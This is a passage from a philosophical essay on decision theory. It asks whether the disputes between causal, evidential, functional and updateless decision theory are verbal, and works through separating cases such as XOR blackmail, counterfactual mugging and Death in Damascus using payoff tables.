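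The technique can also uncover a disagreement. Yudkowsky guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would predict artificial intelligence within thirty years. If they had to describe what they expect to see without using that term, they might find that they expect very different things.

Yudkowsky identifies a real dispute by a difference in what people expect to observe, such as whether Socrates will die after drinking hemlock. This test works well for predictions, but it isn't enough for decision theory. A one-boxer and a two-boxer watching a stranger play Newcomb's game would expect to see exactly the same things, but they could still choose differently when they played it themselves.

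### Newcomb's problem without the word

Take a one-boxer and a two-boxer who both consider the predictor 99% accurate, and bar "rational" along with "wise", "reasonable" and "correct". In the standard problem, they can both accept all of these sentences:

- People who take one box average $990,000, and people who take both average $11,000.
- The predictor prepared the opaque box before the agent chose, and nobody touches it afterward.
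- Whatever the opaque box holds, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than it does.
- Someone who has just taken only the opaque box can expect to find a million in it, and someone who has just taken both can expect to find it empty.
- An agent who turns herself into a one-boxer before the forecast can expect to end up richer than if she hadn't.

The restatement has to avoid every word the parties dispute, not just "rational". The list therefore doesn't say what an agent "would have" received if she had chosen differently, because defenders of CDT and FDT disagree about how to evaluate such claims. Price and Liu would also question whether "cause" is neutral.

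Two-boxers still have an argument without the word "rational". In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, an earlier post in the same debate, omnizoid wrote that decision theory is about what is rational. A commenter told him to stop using the word and say what real-world effects he wanted. The commenter argued that FDT clearly wins if it makes people better off on average and CDT only lets them write in their diaries how rational they are. But the two-boxer gets the $1,000 from the transparent box too, which is a real-world effect. "Better off on average" also depends on which agents we compare.

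Chalmers calls the version of his method for disputes about what something is the subscript gambit. The parties give each proposed meaning of the disputed word its own label. Let "C-rational" mean that an act scores highest on CDT's formula and "E-rational" that it scores highest on EDT's. Both parties agree that two-boxing is C-rational and one-boxing is E-rational. The question is whether they still disagree about anything.

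The parties might still disagree about whether an agent *should* do what is C-rational. But "should" is close enough to "rational" that we can fairly bar it too and introduce "C-should" and "E-should", which the parties also agree about. If we do the same with "ought", "reason to" and "makes sense", they eventually have no sentence left to disagree about. By the ordinary rule, their dispute would then be wholly verbal.

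### Bedrock

The exception to the rule is what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only moral word were "good", barring it could make a moral disagreement impossible to state. The speakers might still disagree but have no other words to express it.

Chalmers thinks this can happen in English too. Suppose a Kantian and a consequentialist agree on every nonmoral fact about an act but disagree about whether it is right. If we bar "right", they will restate their disagreement with "ought". If we bar "ought" as well, they may be unable to state it. Chalmers calls a dispute like this a bedrock dispute, which is substantive rather than verbal but which nobody can explain in more basic terms. He calls the concept in dispute a bedrock concept. Another of his examples is a dispute between people who agree about everything else concerning mice but disagree about whether mice are conscious.

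The test would be worthless if anyone could claim bedrock whenever it was convenient, but Chalmers says the claim is only rarely plausible. For example, two people who agree on everything else about an object but disagree about whether it is a car are arguing about a word. He has no foolproof way to recognize a bedrock concept, but there is some evidence that a concept is bedrock if it keeps appearing in analyses of other concepts and is hard to analyze itself. People disagree about which concepts are bedrock, often because of their deepest philosophical commitments.

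"Ought" is one of Chalmers's main candidates for a bedrock concept, but the senses he lists are moral and epistemic (what people ought to believe). The "ought" in Newcomb's problem is about getting money. Defining it as "what will get her the most money" doesn't settle the dispute, because that phrase can refer to the act with the best expected effects or to the act whose takers can expect to end up richest, and these are the two answers the parties were arguing about. So this "ought" is hard to define in much the same way as the moral one. This is some evidence that it is bedrock, but we would expect the same difficulty if each party meant something different by the word.

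The elimination test is therefore inconclusive for Newcomb's problem. If the two sides can't find a sentence without "rational" that they disagree about, their dispute is either verbal or substantive but too basic to restate in other terms.

### Asking for an act

We can get further by asking each person which boxes they would take. They can answer without words, by reaching for the boxes. Someone choosing on another person's behalf can give an instruction such as "take both", which contains no normative vocabulary.

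Suppose two people would both take one box in Newcomb's problem, but one calls the choice rational and the other calls it irrational but worth doing. If they would also agree about every other case and give everyone the same advice, their dispute is verbal. Cohnitz (2020) says in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to correctly diagnosing a dispute as verbal would be to declare it over. If one person would take both boxes and the other would take only one, they disagree about more than what to call the choice.

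Two people might also agree that two-boxing is rational even though only one of them would do it. Like the futurists, they agree on a sentence but differ on something that matters. A survey limited to which choice is rational would not record that difference.

A single case may not be enough to show whether a dispute is verbal, as the proposal to rename FDT "commitment theory" illustrates. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, the traveler rescued from the desert pays his $1,000 because he committed to it earlier, though he thinks paying is "obviously irrational". An FDT agent also pays but thinks it is rational. If we asked only about this traveler, the difference would look purely verbal. But suppose another traveler reaches the city without ever having made the commitment. An FDT advocate would still tell him to pay. A commitment theorist has no commitment to appeal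 to, and the post says that paying without one would lose the money for no reason.

### A procedure for fixing the scenario

The answers are comparable only if everyone is answering about the same case. Before asking for an act, we should therefore settle five things:

1. **The payoffs.** Say what each outcome is worth to the agent, including anything she cares about besides money, such as pride, loyalty or what happens to copies of her.
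2. **The agent's beliefs.** Give the probability of each forecast on the supposition of each act, and say whether she thinks she might be a simulation.
3. **The time of the prediction.** Say whether it has already happened and whether anything she does can still affect it.
4. **Her information.** Say what she has observed, and in particular whether she can see into the boxes.
5. **What we are evaluating.** Say whether the question is about this act, a policy, a disposition or the design of a machine.

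Then ask "Which boxes do you take?"

The last item on the list needs care because people often answer a question about an act by describing a good plan. Schwarz says it is uncontroversial that an agent who can commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But by "committing" he means something that would effectively turn her later self into an automaton, which would carry out the plan without making a decision. Asking what that later self should decide would be pointless. To compare theories of choice, we need an agent in front of the boxes who can still choose.

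omnizoid and Heighn went through much of this procedure in practice. omnizoid had described someone who creates people who will then cut off their own legs, and objected that FDT tells those people to do it. Heighn wanted more detail and wrote a fuller version. The creator can predict almost perfectly whether a person will cut off their legs, and creates only people who will. The person would rather exist with legs than without them, but would rather exist without legs than not exist. omnizoid accepted this version. Heighn says that an FDT agent who finds herself alive in this case would cut off her legs, while omnizoid says she should keep them. They had agreed on the description and still recommended different acts.

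But their reasons show that they had left something out. Heighn argues that the agent's decision procedure also makes the decision in the creator's head, while the creator considers whether to make her. omnizoid replies that people only make decisions after they exist, and by then there is no chance that they won't exist. A commenter suggested that much of the disagreement was about whether an agent can be mistaken about her own existence. If she might only be part of the creator's simulation, and she wants to exist in the real world, keeping her legs could prevent that. The commenter thought omnizoid's argument works if she is certain that she is real.

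We could try to fix this belief by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious and that the agent knows she is. The June 2026 post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* makes this stipulation for Newcomb's problem. A commenter objected that the agent and the simulation would then differ in a way that influences her decisions, making the simulation a poor predictor of them. The objection is fair, since some details can't be fixed independently of each other. It is safer to stipulate that the predictor doesn't simulate anyone and relies on something like a brain scan or a questionnaire.

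### Different acts, different aims

Two people who would act differently may agree about decision theory and just want different things. Another comment on the 2026 post gives an example. Someone copies you, and one copy must choose between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two scoops for the other copy. If you care only about whichever copy you turn out to be, you want the chooser to pick the two scoops before the copying, but once you know you are the chooser, you want the one scoop for yourself. Someone who cares about both copies equally would pick the two scoops at either time, and both people can be following CDT.

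A commenter on omnizoid's earlier post thought the debate over whether CDT or FDT is more rational was mostly semantic, because people associate the two theories with agents that value different things. The agent they associate with FDT values all of its copies equally, while the one they associate with CDT cares only about the version it finds itself to be. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), thought this was a fair point that helps explain why many people find UDT counterintuitive, but he didn't think the debate was mostly semantic. He added that UDT allows an agent to value its copies unequally, as long as how much it values each one doesn't change with what it observes.

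Another participant objected that FDT doesn't value anything, since an agent's values come from its utility function. In a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, for example, the agent may care only about shortening its own sentence. FDT still recommends cooperating, because the twin will make the same decision, while CDT recommends defecting. The first commenter agreed that this case was stronger for FDT, and said the semantic diagnosis was meant for cases like the transparent Newcomb problem, where one version of the agent makes itself worse off to benefit others.

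The twin case shows that different aims can't explain the whole dispute. For ordinary outcomes, we can check people's aims separately by asking how they would rank the outcomes if someone handed them over. If two people both prefer a shorter prison sentence for themselves and are indifferent to the twin's, but one cooperates and the other defects, their aims don't explain the difference. This check is less helpful for UDT, because nobody can hand over an outcome in a possible world that isn't actual. We can still ask people whether they care about such worlds, but someone who leaves the $1,000 in the transparent problem may not know whether she does so because she cares about them or because she thinks this is how to pursue her own wealth.

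What people say they would do is also imperfect evidence of what they think they should do. A convinced two-boxer might lose her nerve and leave the $1,000 behind. It helps to also ask people what they would advise a stranger to do, since telling someone else to take both boxes requires less nerve than taking them.

Suppose everything on the list is fixed and two people share the same aims and beliefs, but they would still give the same agent different instructions. Then their disagreement is not merely verbal. It may be a bedrock disagreement about what the agent ought to do, or a conflict between plans that no fact settles. Chalmers expects that some people who deny moral facts would still say that moral disputes are not verbal, and they could say the same about this dispute.

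Two people who give the same instruction may still hold different theories. EDT, FDT and UDT all recommend one-boxing in the standard Newcomb's problem, so asking their followers about that case won't reveal any disagreement among them.

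## Cases on which each pair of theories gives different advice

To find out which theories two people hold, we need separating cases. A separating case is a fully described decision problem in which two theories recommend different acts to the same agent. The standard Newcomb's problem separates CDT from the other three theories, but it doesn't show which of their differences from CDT accounts for the different advice. This is a particular problem with FDT, because someone who gives up CDT for FDT changes several things. She starts to treat forecasts and copies of herself as depending on her choice, and she stops using her observations to rule out possibilities. If she then dislikes FDT's advice about two transparent boxes, she can't tell which change is responsible for it.

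### Three ways in which the theories differ

Christiano's grid has two axes: CDT or EDT, and whether to update on observations. In 2021 Bensinger published a conversation, the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, between MIRI researchers and two philosophers at the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead. Carlsmith had been thinking of FDT as roughly an updateless CDT, which would fit into Christiano's grid. Garrabrant thought FDT was mostly about something else, and he described three axes:

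- *Causal or evidential.* To evaluate an act, an agent can suppose that only the act's effects would change, or it can treat the act as evidence about everything else.
- *Updateful or updateless.* An agent can use everything it has learned, or it can evaluate its options from an earlier state of belief.
- *Physical object or algorithm.* An agent can think of itself as one body making one choice, or as a computation that may also run elsewhere, for instance in a predictor's model.

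CDT and EDT, as philosophers usually understand them, are both updateful and differ on the causal or evidential axis. The participants didn't fully agree about where FDT belongs. Demski said it may or may not be updateless. Bensinger thought the 2017 paper was meant to take a side on the algorithm and updateless axes but stay neutral between causal and evidential reasoning. The paper explained FDT in causal terms because that seemed easier for philosophers to follow. Bensinger also quoted Soares's recollection that Wei Dai rejected the paper's focus on causal-style suppositions and hoped for an approach closer to EDT's.

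Demski would divide the third axis further. An agent can think it controls one instance of itself, all of its instances, or its whole policy. Someone who thinks about her instances but not her policy might take one box in the standard Newcomb problem but be confused when both boxes are transparent. Demski thought this was common on LessWrong at one point.

A good case for separating two theories varies one axis and holds the others fixed. In the cases below, the agent cares only about what happens to her. We fix her beliefs and information and ask which act she should choose, as in the procedure for fixing a scenario.

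### The deterministic twin

In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares use to introduce FDT, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. To make the case as clean as possible, suppose they are deterministic programs with the same code and the same inputs, so they are bound to make the same choice. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
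| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If p is the agent's credence that her twin will cooperate, CDT values cooperating at p × $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,000 more, so it recommends defecting. EDT values cooperating at $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,000, because each choice is conclusive evidence that the twin does the same, so it recommends cooperating. FDT assigns the same values as EDT, but it calculates them by supposing in turn that the shared decision function outputs each choice.

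The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, and Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. But the twin case is harder to dismiss as a trick, because nobody in it examines the agent's character and rewards her for being irrational. A causal decision theorist can still reply that the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever her twin does, and that she is merely unlucky to have a twin who defects.

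In a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, a CDT agent could come to cooperate in either of two ways. She could start treating her choice as evidence, as EDT does, or keep reasoning causally but start thinking of herself as the algorithm that both programs run, as FDT does. EDT and FDT therefore both recommend cooperating, while CDT recommends defecting. Becoming updateless wouldn't change her choice, because she has observed nothing that bears on what her twin will do.

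EDT can recommend cooperating even with an imperfect twin. At these payoffs, it does so whenever the agent thinks the chance of a match is above 50.05%, whichever choice she makes. With looser resemblances, the effect can be small. Beckstead asked how he could estimate, even in principle, how many extra votes his own vote brings to a candidate. Demski suggested asking how strongly his decision correlates with other people's. A commenter proposed a simple model with ten voters and two candidates, A and B. Either every voter has a 60% chance of choosing A, or every voter has a 40% chance, and the two possibilities are equally likely. A voter who chooses A should become 60% confident that A is the more popular candidate, and expect 4.68 of the other nine voters to choose A. A voter who chooses B should expect 4.32. An EDT voter would therefore count about a third of an extra vote. FDT has no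 comparable calculation, because it still lacks a map of how such decisions depend on one another.

### XOR blackmail

The next case, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from an earlier paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, sets EDT against CDT and FDT. A homeowner has heard a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A greedy but perfectly honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and forecasts, without error, how the homeowner would respond to a certain letter. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

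- She has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay.

The letter explains all this. In logic, "XOR" means "one or the other but not both". Suppose the chance of termites is 1% before any letter arrives.

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
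| Someone who would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

The homeowner has now received the letter. EDT recommends paying, because if she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. CDT recommends refusing, because paying can't remove termites and costs $1,000 whether or not she has them. FDT also recommends refusing. Her decision function affects whether she receives a letter but not whether she has termites, so FDT compares the expected losses in the table.

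CDT and FDT both advise the homeowner to refuse to pay, but for different reasons. Suppose she refuses, finds termites, and then considers what would have happened if she had paid. If she follows CDT, she thinks she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost another $1,000. This implies that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. If she follows FDT, she thinks the letter would never have come.

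An evidential decision theorist can defend paying by pointing out that, among people who receive letters, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. One-boxers make the same sort of comparison in Newcomb's problem, so anyone who relies on it there has to explain why it fails here. On FDT, the cases differ because the forecast in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's decision function and the termites don't. EDT does not include this distinction. The predictor can therefore collect $1,000 from 99% of EDT agents without doing anything for them, which seems a real weakness of the theory.

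The disagreement also depends on whether the EDT agent updates on the letter. Before it arrives, she would rather be someone who refuses, since that lowers her expected loss by $990. An updateless EDT agent would therefore refuse, as CDT and FDT agents do.

### Transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker

When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent sees the million, CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, while FDT recommends leaving the $1,000.

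An FDT agent facing a 99% accurate predictor calculates an expected $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 for taking it. Unusually, she uses the sight of the million only to identify which output of her decision function she is settling, the one for "I see a million", and not to rule out that the box is empty. If that output is "take everything", the predictor has probably foreseen it and left the box empty. So when she considers taking everything, she assumes the box is probably empty, even though she can see that it is full.

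MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) explain in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that a predictor can't reliably forecast whether an agent will take one box if the agent sees whether the box is full before choosing. An agent could decide to take one box only when the million is missing, and then either forecast would be wrong. The solution is to word the problem so that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

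Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveler whom a driver rescues from the desert only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 in town, has the same structure. Suppose that she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he will pay, and that being left to die is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Once he is in town, paying costs $1,000 and gains him nothing, so CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. FDT looks at the expected losses before the driver decides:

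Someone who would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Someone who wouldn't: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Being someone who would pay the driver is better by $979,010, which is also the difference between $990,010 and $11,000 in the transparent Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems precisely equivalent, and ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that the money is more vivid in one story and death in the other, and that refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that we shouldn't rely much on intuitions this sensitive to framing. But betrayal isn't only a matter of framing, because someone who cares about keeping his word has a reason to pay that counts under CDT. The transparent boxes are therefore a better test, as is MacAskill's Bomb case, in which following the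 better policy means certain death.

An EDT agent would take one box if she couldn't see into it, and she would pay for a blindfold to keep herself from looking. Her choice changes only because she has seen what is in the box. This suggests that FDT and EDT disagree here because EDT updates on what the agent sees and FDT does not. An updateless version of EDT would leave the $1,000, as would an updateless CDT if adopting a policy could still affect the forecast.

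### Counterfactual mugging

Carlsmith asked for a case that distinguishes an agent who evaluates policies but still updates from one who doesn't update. Demski offered counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and she asks for the $100.

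| | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss | Value once she knows it was tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

CDT and EDT recommend refusing, and UDT recommends paying. Evaluating policies doesn't by itself favor paying, because if the agent counts only the possibilities that are still open, the policy of paying on tails is worth −$100, just like the act. Thinking of herself as an algorithm doesn't favor paying either, because no copy of her gains anything if the coin landed tails. Timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's predecessor to FDT, treated the agent as an algorithm that still updated on her observations, and it recommended refusing. Bensinger says FDT and UDT replaced it because of this failure.

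Counterfactual mugging isolates updatelessness better than the transparent boxes do. Someone who leaves the $1,000 still gets a million dollars and can attribute it to being the sort of person who leaves the $1,000, whereas someone who pays the mugger just loses $100. Her policy didn't influence whether the predictor would ask, since that depended on the coin. Any reason to pay has to come from what would have happened if the coin had landed heads, and she knows it landed tails.

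If the predictor's accuracy is q whatever the agent's policy, then before the toss, a policy of paying is worth q × $5,000 − $50 and a policy of refusing is worth (1 − q) × $5,000. Paying is therefore better when q is above 50.5%, which is only slightly better than chance.

UDT's advice depends on the beliefs the agent started with. With a perfect predictor, paying is better only if she initially gave heads a probability above 100 / 10,100, or about 1%. A fair coin easily meets this condition. But if the predictor bets on something else, such as whether a certain historical event happened, two updateless agents with different starting beliefs could get different advice even after learning all the same facts. Demski called the choice of starting point a basic problem with UDT. He asked how much information an agent should ignore, and whether realistic agents have a single set of starting beliefs.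 At times he has thought that updatelessness is doomed and that we need some other way to justify paying.

### The smoking lesion

Philosophers long used the smoking lesion to argue for CDT over EDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and survival is worth $1,000,000.

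If the agent treats smoking as a sure sign of the lesion, EDT's calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem. Not smoking is worth $990,000 and smoking is worth $11,000, so EDT recommends not smoking. CDT recommends smoking because smoking has no effect on the agent's health. FDT also recommends smoking, because the lesion doesn't run anyone's decision function.

But as Neal acknowledges, an agent who notices that she wants to smoke already has the bad news, so it isn't clear that she should treat smoking as a further sign of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so smoking wouldn't be correlated with the lesion there. To preserve the correlation, the agent would have to live among people who decide differently, not know that they do, and not know her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares think the case is unfair to EDT and recommend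 that philosophers abandon it, even though FDT does well in it.

Ellery Eells turned this kind of doubt into a general argument called the tickle defense, named for the idea that the agent might feel a telltale tickle whenever the common cause is present. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) sets out the steps. Let A be smoking, C the lesion, S cancer, and T a complete description of the agent's beliefs and desires.

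1. The lesion can influence her choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once those are fixed, it makes no further difference: P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
2. She knows her own beliefs and desires, so P(T) = 1. Therefore P(A | C) = P(A | not-C).
3. Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A). Smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion.
4. Smoking was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the lesion. Therefore P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).
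5. EDT now assigns cancer the same probability whether she smokes or not, as CDT does, and recommends smoking.

Suppose her craving makes her 90% sure that she has the lesion. Her chance of cancer is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 89.2%, whether or not she smokes. Not smoking is worth $108,000 and smoking $109,000.

The argument's first step fails if the lesion changes how she makes decisions without changing what she wants, as Neal's lesion does, though Eells thought a rational agent could ignore this possibility. The second step fails if she doesn't know her own desires.

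If the defense succeeds, it also applies to Newcomb's problem. EDT recommends two-boxing to an agent who knows everything about herself that the predictor relied on, because she learns nothing more about the opaque box from her choice. Someone who wants EDT to recommend both smoking and one-boxing has to explain why self-knowledge removes the correlation in the first case but not the second. Demski's explanation is that the correlation survives, and EDT recommends one-boxing, if the predictor can forecast the agent's act better than she can; otherwise, an EDT agent learns to two-box. Demski adds that, on some contentious assumptions, a CDT agent who learned about causes from experience would also one-box with a perfect predictor, because no experiment would show that her choice had no effect on the box. He therefore thinks EDT and CDT are harder to separate than people realize.

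### Where the tickle defense fails

The two theories still give different advice in XOR blackmail. EDT recommends paying even if the homeowner knows everything about her own beliefs and desires, including that she is about to pay. The correlation between paying and having no termites comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters, which her self-knowledge doesn't affect.

Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, gives a case in which EDT still disagrees with CDT after the defense removes the correlation. A man at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. If there is popcorn, and only then, the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen too quickly for anyone to notice consciously. He is almost certain that he will go for popcorn only if this signal influences him, so going would be strong evidence that there is some. CDT recommends staying in his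 seat, because there probably isn't any. EDT recommends going. As the man begins to lean toward going, he becomes more confident that there is popcorn. Sobel grants that this process might end with the man's choice giving him no further evidence about the popcorn. But by then he is nearly sure that there is some, so EDT still recommends going.

The defense makes EDT agree with CDT in Newcomb's problem because, if the probability of a full box is the same for both acts, two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever that probability is. In the popcorn case, the probability does matter, and the defense doesn't ensure that the agent ends up with the right one.

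Khan finds a similar problem in Death in Damascus. Death meets a woman in Damascus and tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written in his appointment book the city where he predicts she will be, and his predictions are reliable. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1:

| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | 0 | 10 |
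| She flees | 9 | −1 |

EDT, without the tickle defense, recommends staying, because she will probably die wherever she goes and staying saves the cost of the journey. CDT's advice is unstable, because whichever option she expects to take, she has a reason to take the other. Some causal decision theorists say she should flee with a probability slightly below one half.

Let a be her probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and b the same probability if she flees. EDT values staying at 10a and fleeing at 9 − 10b, so it recommends staying when a + b is greater than 0.9. If Death is right 99% of the time, a is 0.01 and b is 0.99. Khan uses a model developed by Simon Huttegger, in which a and b converge as the agent deliberates and learns about herself. In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends two-boxing wherever the corresponding probabilities meet, but here its advice depends on where they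 meet. If a and b meet at 0.5, staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4. If b falls to meet a at 0.01, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9.

Khan thinks meeting halfway is more plausible, in which case EDT recommends definitely staying and still differs from CDT. EDT would recommend the same mixture as the causal decision theorists only if deliberation followed a very specific route. This is good evidence that the tickle defense doesn't make the two theories equivalent, although it may do so in the cases for which philosophers first proposed it.

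Yudkowsky and Soares use Death in Damascus to argue against CDT. In their version, Death predicts perfectly, but the agent can buy a truly random coin for $1. If she uses the coin to choose a city, she has a 50% chance of escaping. A CDT agent declines. She knows that she will die without the coin, but she evaluates each city as if Death's location were independent of her choice, so at least one city seems to offer a 50% chance of survival for free. FDT recommends staying in Damascus if there is no coin and buying the coin if there is.

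### Drawing the differences

MacDermott and colleagues use causal graphs to state these differences formally. An ordinary causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In a *mechanised* causal graph, each variable also has a mechanism, which determines how it responds to its causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which in these single-choice problems is the same as her policy.

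Their graph of the standard Newcomb problem contains a decision D, a prediction P and a payoff U. Arrows run from D and P to U, because the payoff depends on both. No arrow connects D and P directly. The decision rule, R, has one arrow to D and another to the mechanism that produces the prediction, which in turn has an arrow to P. The decision and the prediction match because both come from the same rule.

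The theories use this graph in different ways:

EDT: E[U | D = d, observations]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), observations]

FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

E[U] is the expected payoff, and "do" means setting a variable from outside instead of learning its value. An EDT agent supposes that she learns her decision, D, which gives her evidence about her rule, R, and therefore about the prediction and the money. A CDT agent sets her decision, which cuts the arrow from R to D. Her decision then gives her no evidence about her rule and affects the payoff only through the direct arrow from D. An FDT agent sets her rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

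If the boxes are transparent, the graph gains an arrow from the prediction P to the decision D, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before she chooses. Under EDT she already knows P, so learning D tells her nothing more about it. FDT's formula doesn't include observations, so setting the decision rule R still changes P. MacDermott and colleagues stress that being updateless in this framework requires both choosing a rule and leaving out the observations.

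In the twin case, the agent's rule and her twin's rule come from the same source code. Setting her rule could mean physically altering her own program, which leaves her twin's unchanged, or changing what the code computes wherever it runs, which adds a causal arrow from her rule to her twin's. MacDermott and colleagues call the second kind of causation logical, and they regard FDT as an updateless CDT that uses it. They treat Garrabrant's third axis as a choice between these two kinds of causation because it doesn't seem to matter for EDT, since evidence about what I will do is also evidence about what agents like me will do.

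This leaves six theories, including two that each differ from CDT in only one respect:

| | Standard Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Take everything | Defect |
| CDT made updateless | One box | Leave the $1,000 | Defect |
| CDT with logical causation | One box | Take everything | Cooperate |
| FDT (both changes) | One box | Leave the $1,000 | Cooperate |

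The two intermediate theories let someone accept part of FDT. A person who would cooperate with her twin but take both transparent boxes agrees with FDT about what depends on her choice but disagrees about updating.

The graphs make the disagreement precise, but someone still has to decide which arrows to draw. Updateless CDT recommends one-boxing here only because an arrow runs from the agent's rule to the prediction. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent could adopt any rule, a causal decision theorist would leave that arrow out. The theories also differ in how an agent could find out what she needs to know. An agent who follows EDT can watch similar agents and record what they choose and what they get. One who follows CDT needs an experiment that assigns acts at random, in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody yet knows what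 experiment would reveal the logical arrows that FDT needs.

### A difference without predictors or lesions

Vassend's argument about doing nothing, published in the journal *Ergo*, is meant to show that EDT and CDT also differ in ordinary cases. Sophisticated versions of EDT deal with the smoking lesion by holding fixed the common cause, or a sign of it such as a craving. Vassend argues that this doesn't help when the best act has no influence on the outcome.

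For example, suppose a patient has a 60% chance of recovering if left alone, and the only two treatments would lower it to 40% and 30%. The doctor should do nothing, which naturally seems to leave the patient's chances as they are. But if she might use either treatment, the overall probability of recovery is below 60%, so in evidential terms doing nothing counts as raising the patient's chances.

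A doctor who follows EDT and has these three probabilities will still do nothing, so EDT and CDT give the same advice here. Vassend objects only to how EDT reaches that advice. He also argues that people often lack precise probabilities and have to decide by this kind of causal inference. If there were no limits on how EDT's defenders could justify their probabilities, he says, the difference between the theories would disappear. That seems right, and it means that in the other cases too, we can compare the advice of EDT and CDT only after we have said what the agent believes and why.

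### FDT against UDT

The game between the copied guard and inmate is the first case here on which FDT and UDT clearly give different advice, at least for the main version of FDT in the 2017 paper. That version recommends defecting in both roles, while UDT recommends cooperating in both, as does the version of FDT that chooses whole policies.

Carlsmith began the 2021 conversation by asking for a case in which FDT and an updateless EDT give different advice. Garrabrant thought it was hard to construct one formally, because an agent with ideal beliefs can use the tickle defense. The example would need an agent whose beliefs depart from the usual rules of probability. He added that all real agents have such beliefs, so the question is still relevant.

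The table below gives each theory's advice in the cases above, assuming that predictors work by modeling the agent's decisions. An asterisk marks an entry that the theory's defenders or interpreters dispute. EDT's entries for the standard Newcomb's problem, the twin and the smoking lesion assume that the tickle defense fails. FDT's entry for counterfactual mugging assumes, as Bensinger does and Demski doesn't, that FDT has to be updateless. UDT's entry for the smoking lesion is uncertain because nobody has fully formalized how UDT treats such correlations.

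| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box* | One box | One box |
| Deterministic twin | Defect | Cooperate* | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Transparent boxes, million visible | Take everything | Take everything | Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay | Pay |
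| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay* | Pay |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke* | Smoke | Smoke* |
| Death in Damascus | Unstable* | Stay* | Stay | Stay |
| Guard and inmate | Defect | Depends on how strongly the agent thinks the copies' choices are correlated | Defect* | Cooperate |

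## The Bomb case and the disagreement that remains

In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent dies because he follows a policy that was worth having. MacAskill presented the case in 2019, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, as an objection to functional decision theory (FDT), and people still argue about it.

A man must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if he takes it he will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, forecast his choice by simulating him. She would put a bomb in Left if, and only if, she expected him to take Right. Her forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she expected him to take Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. He is the last person in the universe. He has a happy life, and he will never meet another agent or face another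 choice that anyone has predicted.

CDT and EDT recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if the man's decision function output "Left", it would also have output "Left" in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and he would not have to pay $100. MacAskill finds this advice much less plausible than even the strangest advice CDT or EDT gives.

### Closing the loopholes

The man's circumstances rule out some ordinary reasons for taking Left. He has nobody to deter or impress, and no later predictor will reward him for being consistent. But the original version leaves other details open, and several people used them in comments on MacAskill's post.

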